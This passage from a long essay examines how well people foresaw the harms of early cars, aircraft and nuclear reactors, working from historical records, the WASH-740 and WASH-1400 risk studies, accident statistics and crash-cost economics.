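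In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag requirement in England. Somebody still had to walk ahead of the vehicle and help with horses, but now only 20 yards ahead. Karl Benz built his first petrol car about seven years later. When light cars began to arrive from France and Germany, the law applied to them too, because they counted as locomotives. The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles under three tons that gave off no visible smoke or vapour from these rules. It allowed them up to 14 miles an hour and required them to carry a bell, and a lamp after dark.

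Speed restrictions of this sort are AEI's classic case of precaution. They support the complaint that a precautionary rule written for one machine can hold back another. Nobody who voted in 1865 had a petrol car in mind, but the rule held back British motoring for perhaps a decade before Parliament changed it. The restrictions are therefore a poor example of people foreseeing the harms of the car and refusing it.

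### The Royal Commission and the dust

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that people cannot foresee a technology's social effects while it is still easy to change, and that by the time they see those effects it has become hard to change. One of his examples is a British Royal Commission that considered dust the most serious problem of the motor car. The example is somewhat unfair to the Commission, though people who doubt forecasts like to repeat it.

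Collingridge dated the Commission to 1908, but the government appointed it in 1905 and it reported in July 1906. Its terms of reference, printed in The Gazette, covered the working of the law, foreign practice, taxation and damage to the roads, but did not mention dust or accidents. When the report came out, The Spectator (1906) did not mention dust in its list of the main recommendations. The Commission wanted to abolish the general speed limit of 20 miles an hour, let local authorities impose a limit of 12 in towns and villages and at dangerous corners, punish drunken drivers, and spend the taxes on cars on better roads. A year later, in Hansard (1907), the government's spokesman in the Lords called the speed limit the crux of any new law.

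The Commission had no doubt, though, that dust did material harm. British roads had a surface of loose broken stone that suited hooves, and fast cars threw up dust from it. Farmers in Cheshire complained of damage, and a market gardener at Brentford told the Commission that dust destroyed the value of his produce. The Commissioners found little dust below 10 miles an hour, much more between 12 and 20, and a slower increase after that.

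People were also counting deaths from motor accidents. Hansard (1908) records a debate in which Lord Willoughby, who had complained chiefly about dust, gave figures he had compiled from newspapers, showing 932 motor accidents and 215 deaths in 1907. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, replied that Britain had about 60,000 cars and 40,000 motorcycles. By his rough calculation, if each covered 100 miles a week, they travelled over 500 million miles a year with only about 1,000 accidents, so he did not think anyone could call the car a dangerous vehicle.

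Montagu's distances and Willoughby's deaths give a rate that neither man worked out:

1. 100,000 vehicles × 100 miles × 52 weeks = 520 million miles a year.
2. 520 million miles ÷ 215 deaths = about one death for every 2.4 million miles.

That rate is more than thirty times the American one today, and newspapers may well have missed some of the deaths. People in 1908 therefore had the figures to judge the danger of a single car, but nobody had a good idea of how many cars there would be. Rapid growth was publicly known. According to *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars*, a press summary of the Commission's findings, the number had gone from 51,000 to 88,600 in the sixteen months to May 1906. Tring Local History's *Roads, and Those in Tring* puts the number at the end of the century at 21 million. A forecaster who knew that figure, and who assumed that deaths per vehicle would stay at the 1907 rate,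 would have predicted about 45,000 British deaths a year. That is thirteen times the actual number in 2000, which was about 3,400, because driving became much safer.

The government had used the growth in motoring as a reason to delay legislation. Lord Allendale told the Lords in 1907 that it would be rash to assume the car was fully developed, and that waiting gave a better chance of a lasting settlement "in the light of further experience". People now make a similar argument for dealing with harms as they appear.

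With experience, people found a remedy for dust. Willoughby had wrongly dismissed special road surfaces as impracticable because he thought wide steel-shod tyres would soon wear through them. A county surveyor had already patented tarmac in 1902, and from 1909 new taxes on cars and petrol paid for a Road Board, which according to Tring Local History put over 90 per cent of its grants into surfaces that kept dust down. There was no such remedy for road deaths, and by 1929, when another Royal Commission reported, The Spectator (1929) observed that accidents had increased almost exactly in proportion to the number of vehicles.

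Tarring roads let cars go as fast as before or faster, so motorists and villagers both wanted it, but making cars less deadly would have meant slowing them down. In July 1908 one Member of Parliament asked the government to stop registering cars that could exceed 20 miles an hour, and another wanted a compulsory governor, a device that limits an engine's speed. John Burns, the minister responsible, replied that the Royal Commission had examined mechanical limits and rejected them, and that as an engineer he knew how people could tamper with governors.

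### Cleaner and safer than the horse

Americans at the turn of the century mostly expected the car to remove harms. Flink's *The Car Culture* collects their predictions, which compared the car with the horse. Horses dropped roughly 2.5 million pounds of manure and 60,000 gallons of urine on New York City's streets every day, and the city removed about 15,000 dead horses a year. Doctors blamed dried dung for dysentery and diarrhoea among city children, and the flies that bred in manure carried over thirty diseases. A 1908 estimate put the cost of not banning horses from New York at about $100 million a year.

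By comparison, the car seemed likely to improve public health. In 1899 *Scientific American* predicted "clean, dustless and odorless" streets, which was at odds with the British evidence of a few years later. *Harper's Weekly* noted in the same year that many people felt safer on a machine than behind an animal with a mind of its own. People commonly believed that a car at 20 miles an hour could stop in less space than a carriage at a moderate trot. Enthusiasts also expected traffic jams and parking problems to disappear, because a car took up half the room of a horse and carriage and did not run on rails.

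The forecast about manure came true, but the one about safety was wrong for pedestrians, and some contemporaries knew enough to say so. Gordon mentions several early films, including *How It Feels to Be Run Over* (1900), and finds that the noise of cars, the street space they took up and the danger of their speed were all well known in these years. American lawmakers responded mildly. By 1906 most states had speed limits of 20 to 25 miles an hour on the open road, which Flink considers barely safe on narrow dirt roads full of horses, and the limits later became more lenient. By 1909 only twelve states and the District of Columbia required every driver to have a licence, and most states that issued licences let people get them by post.

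Flink insists that hostility to the car itself was rare. From about 1904 to 1906, farmers were angry about speeding tourists who endangered their animals and covered their crops with dust, but in 1905 their national organisation resolved that the car "must be accepted". Even a Long Island society that fiercely opposed speeding declared that it had nothing against cars. So the people who saw the danger early generally wanted conditions on driving, and it is hard to find anyone influential who wanted to give up the car.

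### The fight over American streets

More than 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents between 1920 and 1929, three to four times as many as in the decade before, according to Gordon. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians. *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) describes public grief and anger that later generations have largely forgotten. City people had thought of the street as a place for walkers, streetcars and playing children, and they saw the car as an intruder. Newspapers and letter-writers called cars "juggernauts" and "death cars". When a car killed a child, parents tended to blame someone other than the child.

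Anger over cars led some 42,000 people in Cincinnati to sign a petition in 1923 that would have required every car in the city to have a governor, a device set to cut the engine at 25 miles an hour. Dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it that November.

Norton argues that from the mid-1920s car makers, dealers and clubs, who called themselves "motordom", stopped defending the car under the old customs of the street and set out to change them. They promoted the idea that a person who crossed in the wrong place was a "jaywalker", and they presented low speed limits as an attack on freedom. By 1930 most people agreed that streets were chiefly for motor traffic. Norton judges that motordom improved the car's reputation less by reducing deaths than by getting others to share the blame for them.

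Norton's account complicates Gates's list of speed limits, safety standards and licences, because Americans also responded to the deaths by teaching children and pedestrians to stay out of the way. Whether this counts as dealing with the harm depends on who should have had the right to the street, and Norton gives evidence that many people in 1920 would have answered differently from most people in 1930.

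The protest of the 1920s was also a reaction to deaths that had already happened rather than foresight. By then the country had millions of cars, and a limit that would have disrupted little in 1905 now threatened a large industry and its customers' habits.

### What hardly anyone considered

Flink lists several costs of cars that he thinks no one foresaw. One is the total expense of a country in which nearly everybody drives, including roads, repairs, insurance and accidents. He believes this far exceeds what any conceivable system of trains and trams would have cost, though economists could dispute that comparison. His other main example is pollution from exhaust, which no one expected to become more dangerous and more expensive than horse manure.

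Lawmakers considered the exhaust they could see. The British Act of 1896 allowed only cars that gave off no visible vapour, and the Commission of 1906 wanted to make annoying smoke an offence. But smog forms when sunlight acts on gases that are mostly invisible as they leave the exhaust pipe, and chemists in Los Angeles worked this out only around 1950. In Stirling's terms, smog was a matter of ignorance in 1900, so even a cautious committee could not have listed it as a risk. Leaded petrol was different, because doctors objected to it when it went on sale in the 1920s.

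Carbon dioxide falls somewhere in between. In 1896, the year Parliament eased restrictions on light cars, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees. He was trying to explain the ice ages, and he later wrote that a warmer climate would be pleasant. Anyone could have applied his physics to engines. But to foresee the harm, they would also have had to forecast a billion vehicles and decide, against Arrhenius, that the warming would be bad. The harm was therefore foreseeable in 1900 only in a very loose sense.

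People foresaw much of the redesign of cities, but they expected it to be an improvement. *Scientific American* proposed in 1896 to tear out the streetcar rails and lay asphalt from kerb to kerb. Others predicted a boom in suburban building and healthier workers who would drive home to the suburbs. They did not foresee that a city rebuilt for cars would leave people who could not drive, or did not want to, with few other ways of getting about.

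The argument's first premise, that the harms of the car were serious and foreseeable, is therefore only partly true. People in 1906 knew that cars killed pedestrians and raised dust, but they did not foresee most of the harms that critics of the car now cite. A rule against serious foreseeable harm would have had to stop the car on the basis of a few hundred deaths a year.

### Bombs from the air

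Unlike with cars, people foresaw the worst harm from aircraft before the aeroplane existed. At the Hague peace conference in 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany and France, among others, did not sign. An Italian pilot dropped bombs by hand from an aeroplane over Libya in 1911, and German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War.

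In 1908, H. G. Wells published *The War in the Air*, a novel in which German airships bomb New York and the war that follows brings down civilisation. Aircraft did later bomb cities, as he foresaw, but war has not so far brought down civilisation.

British officials later estimated how many people bombing would kill or injure. They calculated the casualties per ton of bombs in the few raids of the First World War, then multiplied by the tonnage they thought Germany could deliver. By 1937 they expected a 60-day attack to kill about 600,000 people and injure twice as many, as Richard Titmuss recounts in his official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). The Blitz, which lasted eight months from September 1940, killed about 43,000. The officials had overestimated both the tonnage and the deaths per ton.

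The exaggerated forecast led the government to empty hospital beds and move about 1.5 million people, mostly children and mothers, out of the cities in September 1939, before any bombs fell. Some historians think that fear of bombing also made British ministers more willing to give in to Hitler in 1938. If so, the forecast itself did harm, as Harris and Holm would expect when people give extra weight to bad news.

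The forecast still deserves to be taken seriously. Allied bombing later killed several hundred thousand civilians in Germany and several hundred thousand more in Japan. A 1937 prediction that bombers would kill 600,000 people in a single unnamed country would not have been far wrong.

Bombing also led to the one serious attempt to give up part of aviation. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, governments discussed abolishing bombers. Because a country could turn its airliners into bombers, some delegations also wanted to put civil aviation under international control. The talks failed, and Germany walked out in 1933. Governments kept their bombers because they did not trust each other to give them up, not because anyone at Geneva had shown that the benefits outweighed the harm. Giving up bombers but keeping airliners might have been a good choice, if anyone could have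 enforced it. People who cite aircraft as a technology that it would have been a mistake to forbid miss this option, because they count airliners and bombers as one invention.

### The people on board

People knew from the start that flying could kill those who tried it. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and Thomas Selfridge, an army officer, was killed in 1908 as Orville Wright's passenger. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in 1903 that an aeroplane would begin to fall if it slowed down, and he could not see how it would land without being wrecked.

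Early flying was dangerous. The United States Post Office flew the mail with its own pilots from 1918 to 1927, often in bad weather and with few instruments, and more than 30 of the roughly 200 men it hired died in the service. Anyone who extrapolated from those deaths would have ruled out flying as public transport. Enthusiasts at the time predicted that families would soon own aeroplanes as they owned cars. Neither group foresaw that airlines would become one of the safest ways to travel while few people owned an aircraft.

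Airmail pilots had chosen their work and knew what it was like, whereas pedestrians in the 1920s had not chosen the danger from cars. Much of the early learning in aviation came through harm to volunteers, while most of the people killed by cars in cities were not in a car. Bombing was the exception in aviation, because the people being bombed had not chosen the risk.

| Harm | When people foresaw it | Who foresaw it | Did anyone act? | What happened |
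| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frightened horses | By 1861, for steam engines | Members of Parliament | Yes, with the Locomotive Acts | Horses left the roads |
| Dust | Once cars were in use, by 1906 | Farmers, villagers, the Royal Commission | Yes, with tarred roads | The problem largely ended |
| Road deaths | The danger by 1900, but not its scale | Film-makers, legislators, opponents of speeding | Partly; many American limits were later relaxed | Over 210,000 American deaths in the 1920s |
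| Smog | Not before it occurred | Nobody known | Only against visible smoke | Cars polluted the air of large cities |
| Warming from carbon dioxide | The mechanism in 1896, without reference to cars | Arrhenius, who expected it to be pleasant | No | Cars and aircraft became large sources |
| Cities rebuilt for cars | Around 1900, as a benefit | Enthusiasts for the car | They encouraged it | Few alternatives to driving in many American cities |
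| Bombing of cities | By 1899 | Diplomats, then Wells and British officials | Yes, but the bans failed | About 43,000 deaths in the Blitz and far more in Germany and Japan |
| Deaths of pilots and passengers | From the first flights | Nearly everyone | Little at first | Heavy early losses, then very safe airlines |

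## How accurate were the early forecasts of nuclear accidents?

In 1906 there was no official estimate of how many people cars would kill. The United States had an official estimate of how many people a nuclear accident might kill before its first full-scale nuclear power station opened, and two more by 1975. All three were made before any such accident had happened in a commercial reactor, so they can be compared with the later record.

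The forecasters worried about an accident in which a reactor overheats. A reactor still produces heat after operators shut it down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. If every cooling system fails, the fuel melts. People outside the plant are in danger if the containment building, a strong and nearly airtight shell around the reactor, then fails too.

### The first study and its unpublished sequel

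In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on who would pay for a nuclear accident, and its atomic energy committee wanted to know how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced an estimate, which the Atomic Energy Commission published that March as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. The analysts assumed a reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat, small by later standards. They put it 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter.

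In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the government historian Wellock (2021) describes the accident that early forecasters imagined, in which the cooling water suddenly escapes and both the emergency cooling and the containment fail. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts the toll at up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of damage. These figures were an upper limit, not a prediction for a typical accident, but opponents of nuclear power often quoted them without saying so.

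To estimate the probability, the Commission polled experts and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would lend credence to the idea that the probability could be estimated.

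Congress asked for an update in 1964, expecting newer safety systems to reduce the estimated harm. Instead, the worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material. The Commission then looked for a probability small enough to put that number in context. A contractor, working from limited operating experience, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years. With 1,000 reactors, that limit allowed two major accidents a year.

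A figure like one in 500 mostly reflects how short the record was. Suppose reactors had run for a combined 500 years without a major accident. Even if the true rate were one in 500, there would be a 37 per cent chance of such a clean record, so the record does not rule that rate out. A second estimate, which relied more on judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. The Commission's staff thought both estimates useless. The Commission did not release the update until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue for it.

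Experts disagreed almost as widely about single components. Around 1969 they argued over how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed. General Electric, which built reactors, put the chance at less than one in 400 trillion. The Commission's staff preferred one in 1,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the Commission, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

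### How to calculate the chance of something that has never happened

Starting in 1972, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the third study. His team used two kinds of diagram that engineers had developed for missiles and spacecraft. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it. The team used fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch in the event trees.

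In a simple example with an invented number, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Emergency cooling then either works and the fuel survives, or fails and the fuel melts.

1. Emergency cooling fails if its power supply fails or if both of its pumps fail.
2. The power supply fails one time in 10,000, which is 0.0001.
3. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time.
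4. The chance that emergency cooling fails is therefore about 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002.
5. The chance of a melt from this cause is 0.001 × 0.0002, or one in 5 million reactor-years.

Step 3 is the weak point because the two pumps may not fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Both pumps now fail about 0.0011 of the time instead of 0.0001, and the chance of a melt rises sixfold, to about one in 830,000. Competent people could arrive at one in 400 trillion because they multiplied small probabilities as if the failures were independent.

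Rasmussen's team of about 60 people spent three years and $4 million analysing thousands of such paths. They matched the possible releases with weather and census data in 140,000 combinations. Their report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. It estimated that most melts would do little harm outside the plant, and that the most likely one would kill fewer than one person. It put the chance of an accident causing ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million per reactor-year, and the chance of one causing 1,000 or more at one in 100 million. The largest accident it reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and had a chance of about one in a billion.

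The study's sponsors wanted reassurance. One senior official hoped it would "bury" WASH-740, and a commissioner said he would oppose it if it showed a single death. In Wellock's account, they approved the full study in 1973 after Rasmussen offered a rough figure of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. The detailed work then gave a much higher figure for meltdowns in general. It found that the main causes were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The forecast was more pessimistic about frequency than the agency's own experts had been, even though the agency wanted good news, which counts in favour of the forecasters' honesty.

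### What the Lewis committee found

After critics attacked the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation in 1975, asked seven experts led by the physicist Hal Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that he had greatly understated the margin of error.

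Some of the errors the committee listed made reactors look too safe. Rasmussen's team had treated common-cause failures inadequately, and its reasons for dismissing fires and earthquakes as minor risks did not convince the committee. Other errors made reactors look too dangerous. For example, the team gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as staff at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. The committee was harshest about the executive summary, the part that most people read. The summary compared early deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from air crashes and meteorites, but did not make clear enough how uncertain the estimates were or that accidents could also cause cancers later.

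Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a nuclear industry reply, argued that Rasmussen's average was probably 12 times too high. It also found the error range too narrow, by a factor of 13. The study's critics also considered the range too narrow, but they disagreed with its defenders about the average.

The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water drained away, operators misread their instruments, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were neglecting it. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the committee, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right".

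### One melt expected, three accidents observed

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, had counted 20,551 reactor-years of operation worldwide by January 2026. At the forecast rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, there should have been about one meltdown in that time. Three well-known accidents have involved five reactors: one at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

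The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each number of rare, independent events, so it can be used to measure how surprising that is. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly *k* events is λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!. With λ = 1.03, there is a 36 per cent chance of no melts, 37 per cent of one, 19 per cent of two and about 8.5 per cent of three or more. These probabilities depend heavily on which events are counted.

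| What counts | Events | Expected number | Chance of at least that many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three accidents | 3 | 1.03 | 8.5% |
| The same three and a partial melt near Dumfries, Scotland, in 1967 | 4 | 1.03 | 2% |
| Each of the five reactors separately | 5 | 1.03 | 0.4% |
| American reactors only, with about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |

The third row is the least reliable, though it appears to count heavily against the forecasts. The formula requires independent failures, but the same tsunami knocked out the cooling of all three Fukushima reactors. Counting Fukushima once is statistically sounder, but it makes the method look slightly better than it should, because an analysis that treats reactors one at a time can easily miss a flood that disables several together.

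The list of accidents is debatable too. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, a chapter by the physicist Thomas Rose and the statistician Trevor Sweeting, includes Dumfries. It leaves out a 1966 melt near Monroe, Michigan, and a 1969 accident at Lucens, Switzerland, because those reactors were experimental. The IAEA includes both reactors in its database, so anyone who uses its total should arguably count their accidents.

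Rasmussen also studied only large American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a graphite core, no full containment building and a tendency to gain power as its cooling water boiled. Leaving it out reduces the count to two, and the chance of two or more is at most 27 per cent. The last row of the table is the fairest test of the team's claim, and one accident in 5,000 reactor-years is very weak evidence against it.

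Another reason not to call the forecast refuted is that the team gave its probabilities an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction. At the pessimistic end, one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, the expected number by now would be about five, and the chance of three or more would be 89 per cent. The record therefore suggests that one in 20,000 was too low for the world's reactors, but the record is well within the stated range. It is much stronger evidence against the industry's reply, because if the true rate had been 12 times lower than one in 20,000, the chance of three accidents worldwide would have been about one in 10,000.

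### Later estimates

Other researchers have estimated the risk from accidents that have happened. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, concluded that severe accidents were likely to be more frequent than people had expected. In their longer chapter, they divided four core melts by the 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, which gives about one melt per 3,700 reactor-years. The 95 per cent interval is wide because there were so few melts. It runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, which excludes Rasmussen's figure.

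Their count stops in the year of an accident, which tends to raise the estimated rate. Reactors have since run for almost 5,800 more reactor-years without a known core melt. If the true rate were one in 3,700 reactor-years, the chance of no core melt in that time would be about 21 per cent, so the later record does not disprove their estimate, but including it lowers the rate to about one in 5,100.

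In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette measured accidents by cost instead. They collected 174 accidents since 1946, including some at mines and fuel plants, and counted each death as a $6 million loss. The rate of accidents costing over $20 million began falling in the 1970s and then levelled off at two or three a year per 1,000 reactors. After about 1980 the typical accident also cost less, but extreme ones accounted for more of the total cost. Fukushima alone made up about 60 per cent of all the losses. In their model, an accident ten times as costly as another is more than a quarter as likely.

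From this they calculated a 50 per cent chance of a loss as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. A year later, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by the same three researchers, used 216 events and gave a range of 60 to 150 years for a loss of that size. When the largest accident dominates the total, a modest change in the data or the method changes the estimate a lot, so neither figure is precise.

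Specialists in Rasmussen's kind of analysis reply that critics are comparing different sets of accidents. Most plant studies cover only faults that begin inside a plant during normal operation, while the historical record includes accidents from all causes, including tsunamis. This is a fair defence of the method, but a government that took the resulting number to be the whole risk would still have underestimated the danger.

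### What happened to people at Chernobyl and Fukushima

Rasmussen's team had predicted that thyroid illness would be the most visible consequence of a large release and that it would seldom kill. At Chernobyl, the explosion killed two workers, and acute radiation sickness killed 28 more workers and firefighters within months, but no members of the public. The main harm that doctors could observe outside the plant came from radioactive iodine in milk. By 2005, more than 6,000 thyroid cancers had been diagnosed among people who were under 18 in the affected regions at the time of the accident. Radiation had probably caused a large share of these cancers, 15 of which had been fatal.

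All the larger death tolls for Chernobyl are calculated estimates. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of the three most affected countries, projected that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people would eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation. The World Health Organization's figure of about 9,000 also includes less exposed people in the same countries. The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065 (range 6,700 to 38,000). These estimates differ mainly in how many lightly exposed people they include.

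Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation reported in 2021 finding no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, and it expected any future rise in cancer to be too small to detect. Japan's government has accepted that one worker's death from lung cancer resulted from his work at the plant.

Leaving home did far more harm. More than 150,000 people moved away, and dozens of hospital patients died during or soon after a hurried evacuation. Japanese officials attribute over 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture, mostly of old people, to the hardships that followed the disaster. The earthquake and tsunami would have caused some of these deaths even if the reactors had survived. But the tsunami hit the nearby prefectures of Miyagi and Iwate harder, and officials there counted only about 930 and 470 such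 deaths. The nuclear evacuation probably explains most of the difference.

None of the three American forecasts is known for an estimate of deaths caused by evacuation. Rasmussen's model included evacuation as a way to move people out of the path of the radioactive cloud, and the casualties in the study's summary are all from radiation. This was an important omission, because officials deciding whether to evacuate an area need to know the dangers of both leaving and staying.

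### The linear no-threshold assumption

The cancer projections depend on the linear no-threshold assumption, under which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose of radiation and even the smallest dose carries some risk. The risk of fatal cancer is roughly 5 per cent per sievert under international guidelines. A sievert is several hundred times the dose most people receive from natural sources in a year.

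Suppose an accident exposes a million people to 0.01 sieverts each. The total dose is 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 person-sieverts, which at a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert gives 500 deaths. If radiation were harmless below 0.1 sieverts, the same accident would cause none. After a large accident, most of the total dose is spread over people who each receive very little, so the assumption that risk stays proportional to dose even at low doses can account for nearly all the predicted deaths.

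Counting deaths afterwards won't settle whether the forecast was right. About 200,000 of those million people would die of cancer anyway, and that number would vary by about 400 through chance. An increase of 500 due to radiation could easily go unnoticed, and an increase of that size could also appear if radiation had caused no deaths.

Survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan show a clear rise in cancer above roughly a tenth of a sievert, but the effect of smaller doses is disputed. The linear rule assumes that the risk stays proportional to the dose, however small. A letter in the journal Inference argues that the data favour this rule, and cites research on 2 million Swiss children in which cancer increased with natural background radiation. A large study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, published in 2023, also supports a risk at low doses. The French academies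 of science and medicine objected in 2005 that cells repair small amounts of damage, so the rule probably exaggerates the risk. The United Nations committee advises against multiplying very small doses by very large populations to predict deaths. The rule provides a reasonable safety margin for limiting exposure, but forecasts based on it could be far too high or far too low, and a forecast of no deaths from low doses would also be a guess.

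The assumption about low doses affects the forecasts of cancers in WASH-1400. For example, WASH-1400 predicted 170 cancers a year after a one-in-a-million accident, or about 5,000 over 30 years, which is similar to the later projections for Chernobyl. The assumption does not affect the headline figures of 3,400 deaths in WASH-740 and 3,300 in WASH-1400, because these were early deaths from high doses, which nobody disputes are dangerous.

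### Weinberg's unanswerable questions

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and strongly supported nuclear power, argued in 1972 that some questions can be asked of science but not answered by it. He called them "trans-scientific", and his examples included the effects of low doses of radiation and the likelihood of very rare reactor accidents. Both questions are clear, but the experiments needed to answer them would be too large to run. By his estimate, detecting the genetic effect of a small dose would take 8 billion mice. To measure the rate of catastrophic accidents directly, engineers might have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

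Weinberg was right about low doses, since half a century of larger studies has narrowed the dispute without ending it. He was only partly right about reactors. The world has accumulated 20,551 reactor-years of experience, about a five-hundredth of the ten million he imagined. That is enough to reject the old belief that meltdowns happen once in a million reactor-years, because the chance of three by now would then have been about one in 700,000. It is also enough to place the average rate between one in a few thousand reactor-years and one in roughly 20,000. But it cannot show how often an accident would kill thousands of people quickly, since none has.

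Experts before 1975 made meltdowns seem far too unlikely, and Rasmussen's estimate of their frequency was probably also too low, perhaps by a factor of four or five. The 1957 and 1965 worst-case estimates of early deaths look far too high if read as predictions, but Rasmussen's expectation that most meltdowns would cause few early deaths has held up.

Rasmussen's largest errors were about land and money. His team thought the largest accident might force people to leave 290 square miles and cost $14 billion, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. Fukushima's evacuation zones covered more than 400 square miles. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of compensation, decontamination and waste storage at about 13.5 trillion yen, then roughly $120 billion. Rasmussen's $14 billion was worth about $60 billion by that time. Part of the gap is because three reactors failed at Fukushima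 and he had considered only one at a time. But if his figures had been right, the chance of a loss even half as large as Fukushima's by now would have been about one in 50,000.

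## Were cars and aircraft worth the harm they did?

Road deaths are common enough to count, whereas reactor accidents are so rare that people still argue about how often to expect them. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths at 1.16 million worldwide in 2025. Deaths per head of population have fallen by 21 per cent since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9 per cent, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*, though the world's roads gained more than a billion motor vehicles in that time. In the United States, 36,640 people died on the roads in 2025, about 7 per cent fewer than the year before, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

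The argument's third premise is that it would have been a mistake to forbid the car. People usually assume this, but the death toll is large enough to make it worth checking. Miner, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Car harm*, estimate that cars and the system around them have killed 60 to 80 million people since their invention, about as many as the two world wars combined. They count crashes involving any motor vehicle, including buses, lorries and motorcycles, and add deaths from traffic-related air pollution and some kinds of lead exposure. They leave out deaths from noise, lack of exercise and deliberate violence. They do not weigh the benefits, because they think research and policy have neglected the harms for decades.

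Their estimate of 60 to 80 million deaths is a gross total. Without cars, some people would have died travelling in other ways, and others would have died because no ambulance reached them in time. Premise 3 depends on the net number of lives that would have been saved if nobody had invented the car, which is smaller.

### How economists price a crash

Motor vehicle crashes in the United States in 2019 killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, put the direct cost at $340 billion, or 1.6 per cent of the country's GDP. This covers repairs, lost work, medical care, insurance, legal costs and traffic jams. Adding the value of lost life and health raises the total to $1.37 trillion.

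Most of that increase depends on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $109 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10.9 million to prevent one expected death. Blincoe and colleagues use that value for 2019, and the U.S. Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million. Much of the evidence comes from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, and estimates run from a few million dollars to over $30 million, so the $1.37 trillion is a rough figure. Deaths make up only about 30 per cent of that total, and injuries make up most of the rest.

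### What travellers gained

Economists usually measure the benefit of faster transport by the time it saves, and value an hour at a traveller's wage or some fraction of it. Blincoe and colleagues, who need such a value to price traffic jams, put an hour for the people in one vehicle at about $30 on most kinds of road. With some invented speeds, that is enough for a rough comparison:

1. Americans drove about 3.27 trillion miles in 2019, so the harm from crashes came to about 42 cents a mile.
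2. A car that averages 30 miles an hour takes two minutes to go a mile.
3. A streetcar that averages 12 miles an hour, including the wait, takes five minutes. The car saves three minutes, worth $1.50, which is more than three times the crash harm.
4. A good train that averages 25 miles an hour from door to door takes 2.4 minutes. The car saves 24 seconds, worth 20 cents, which is less than half the crash harm.

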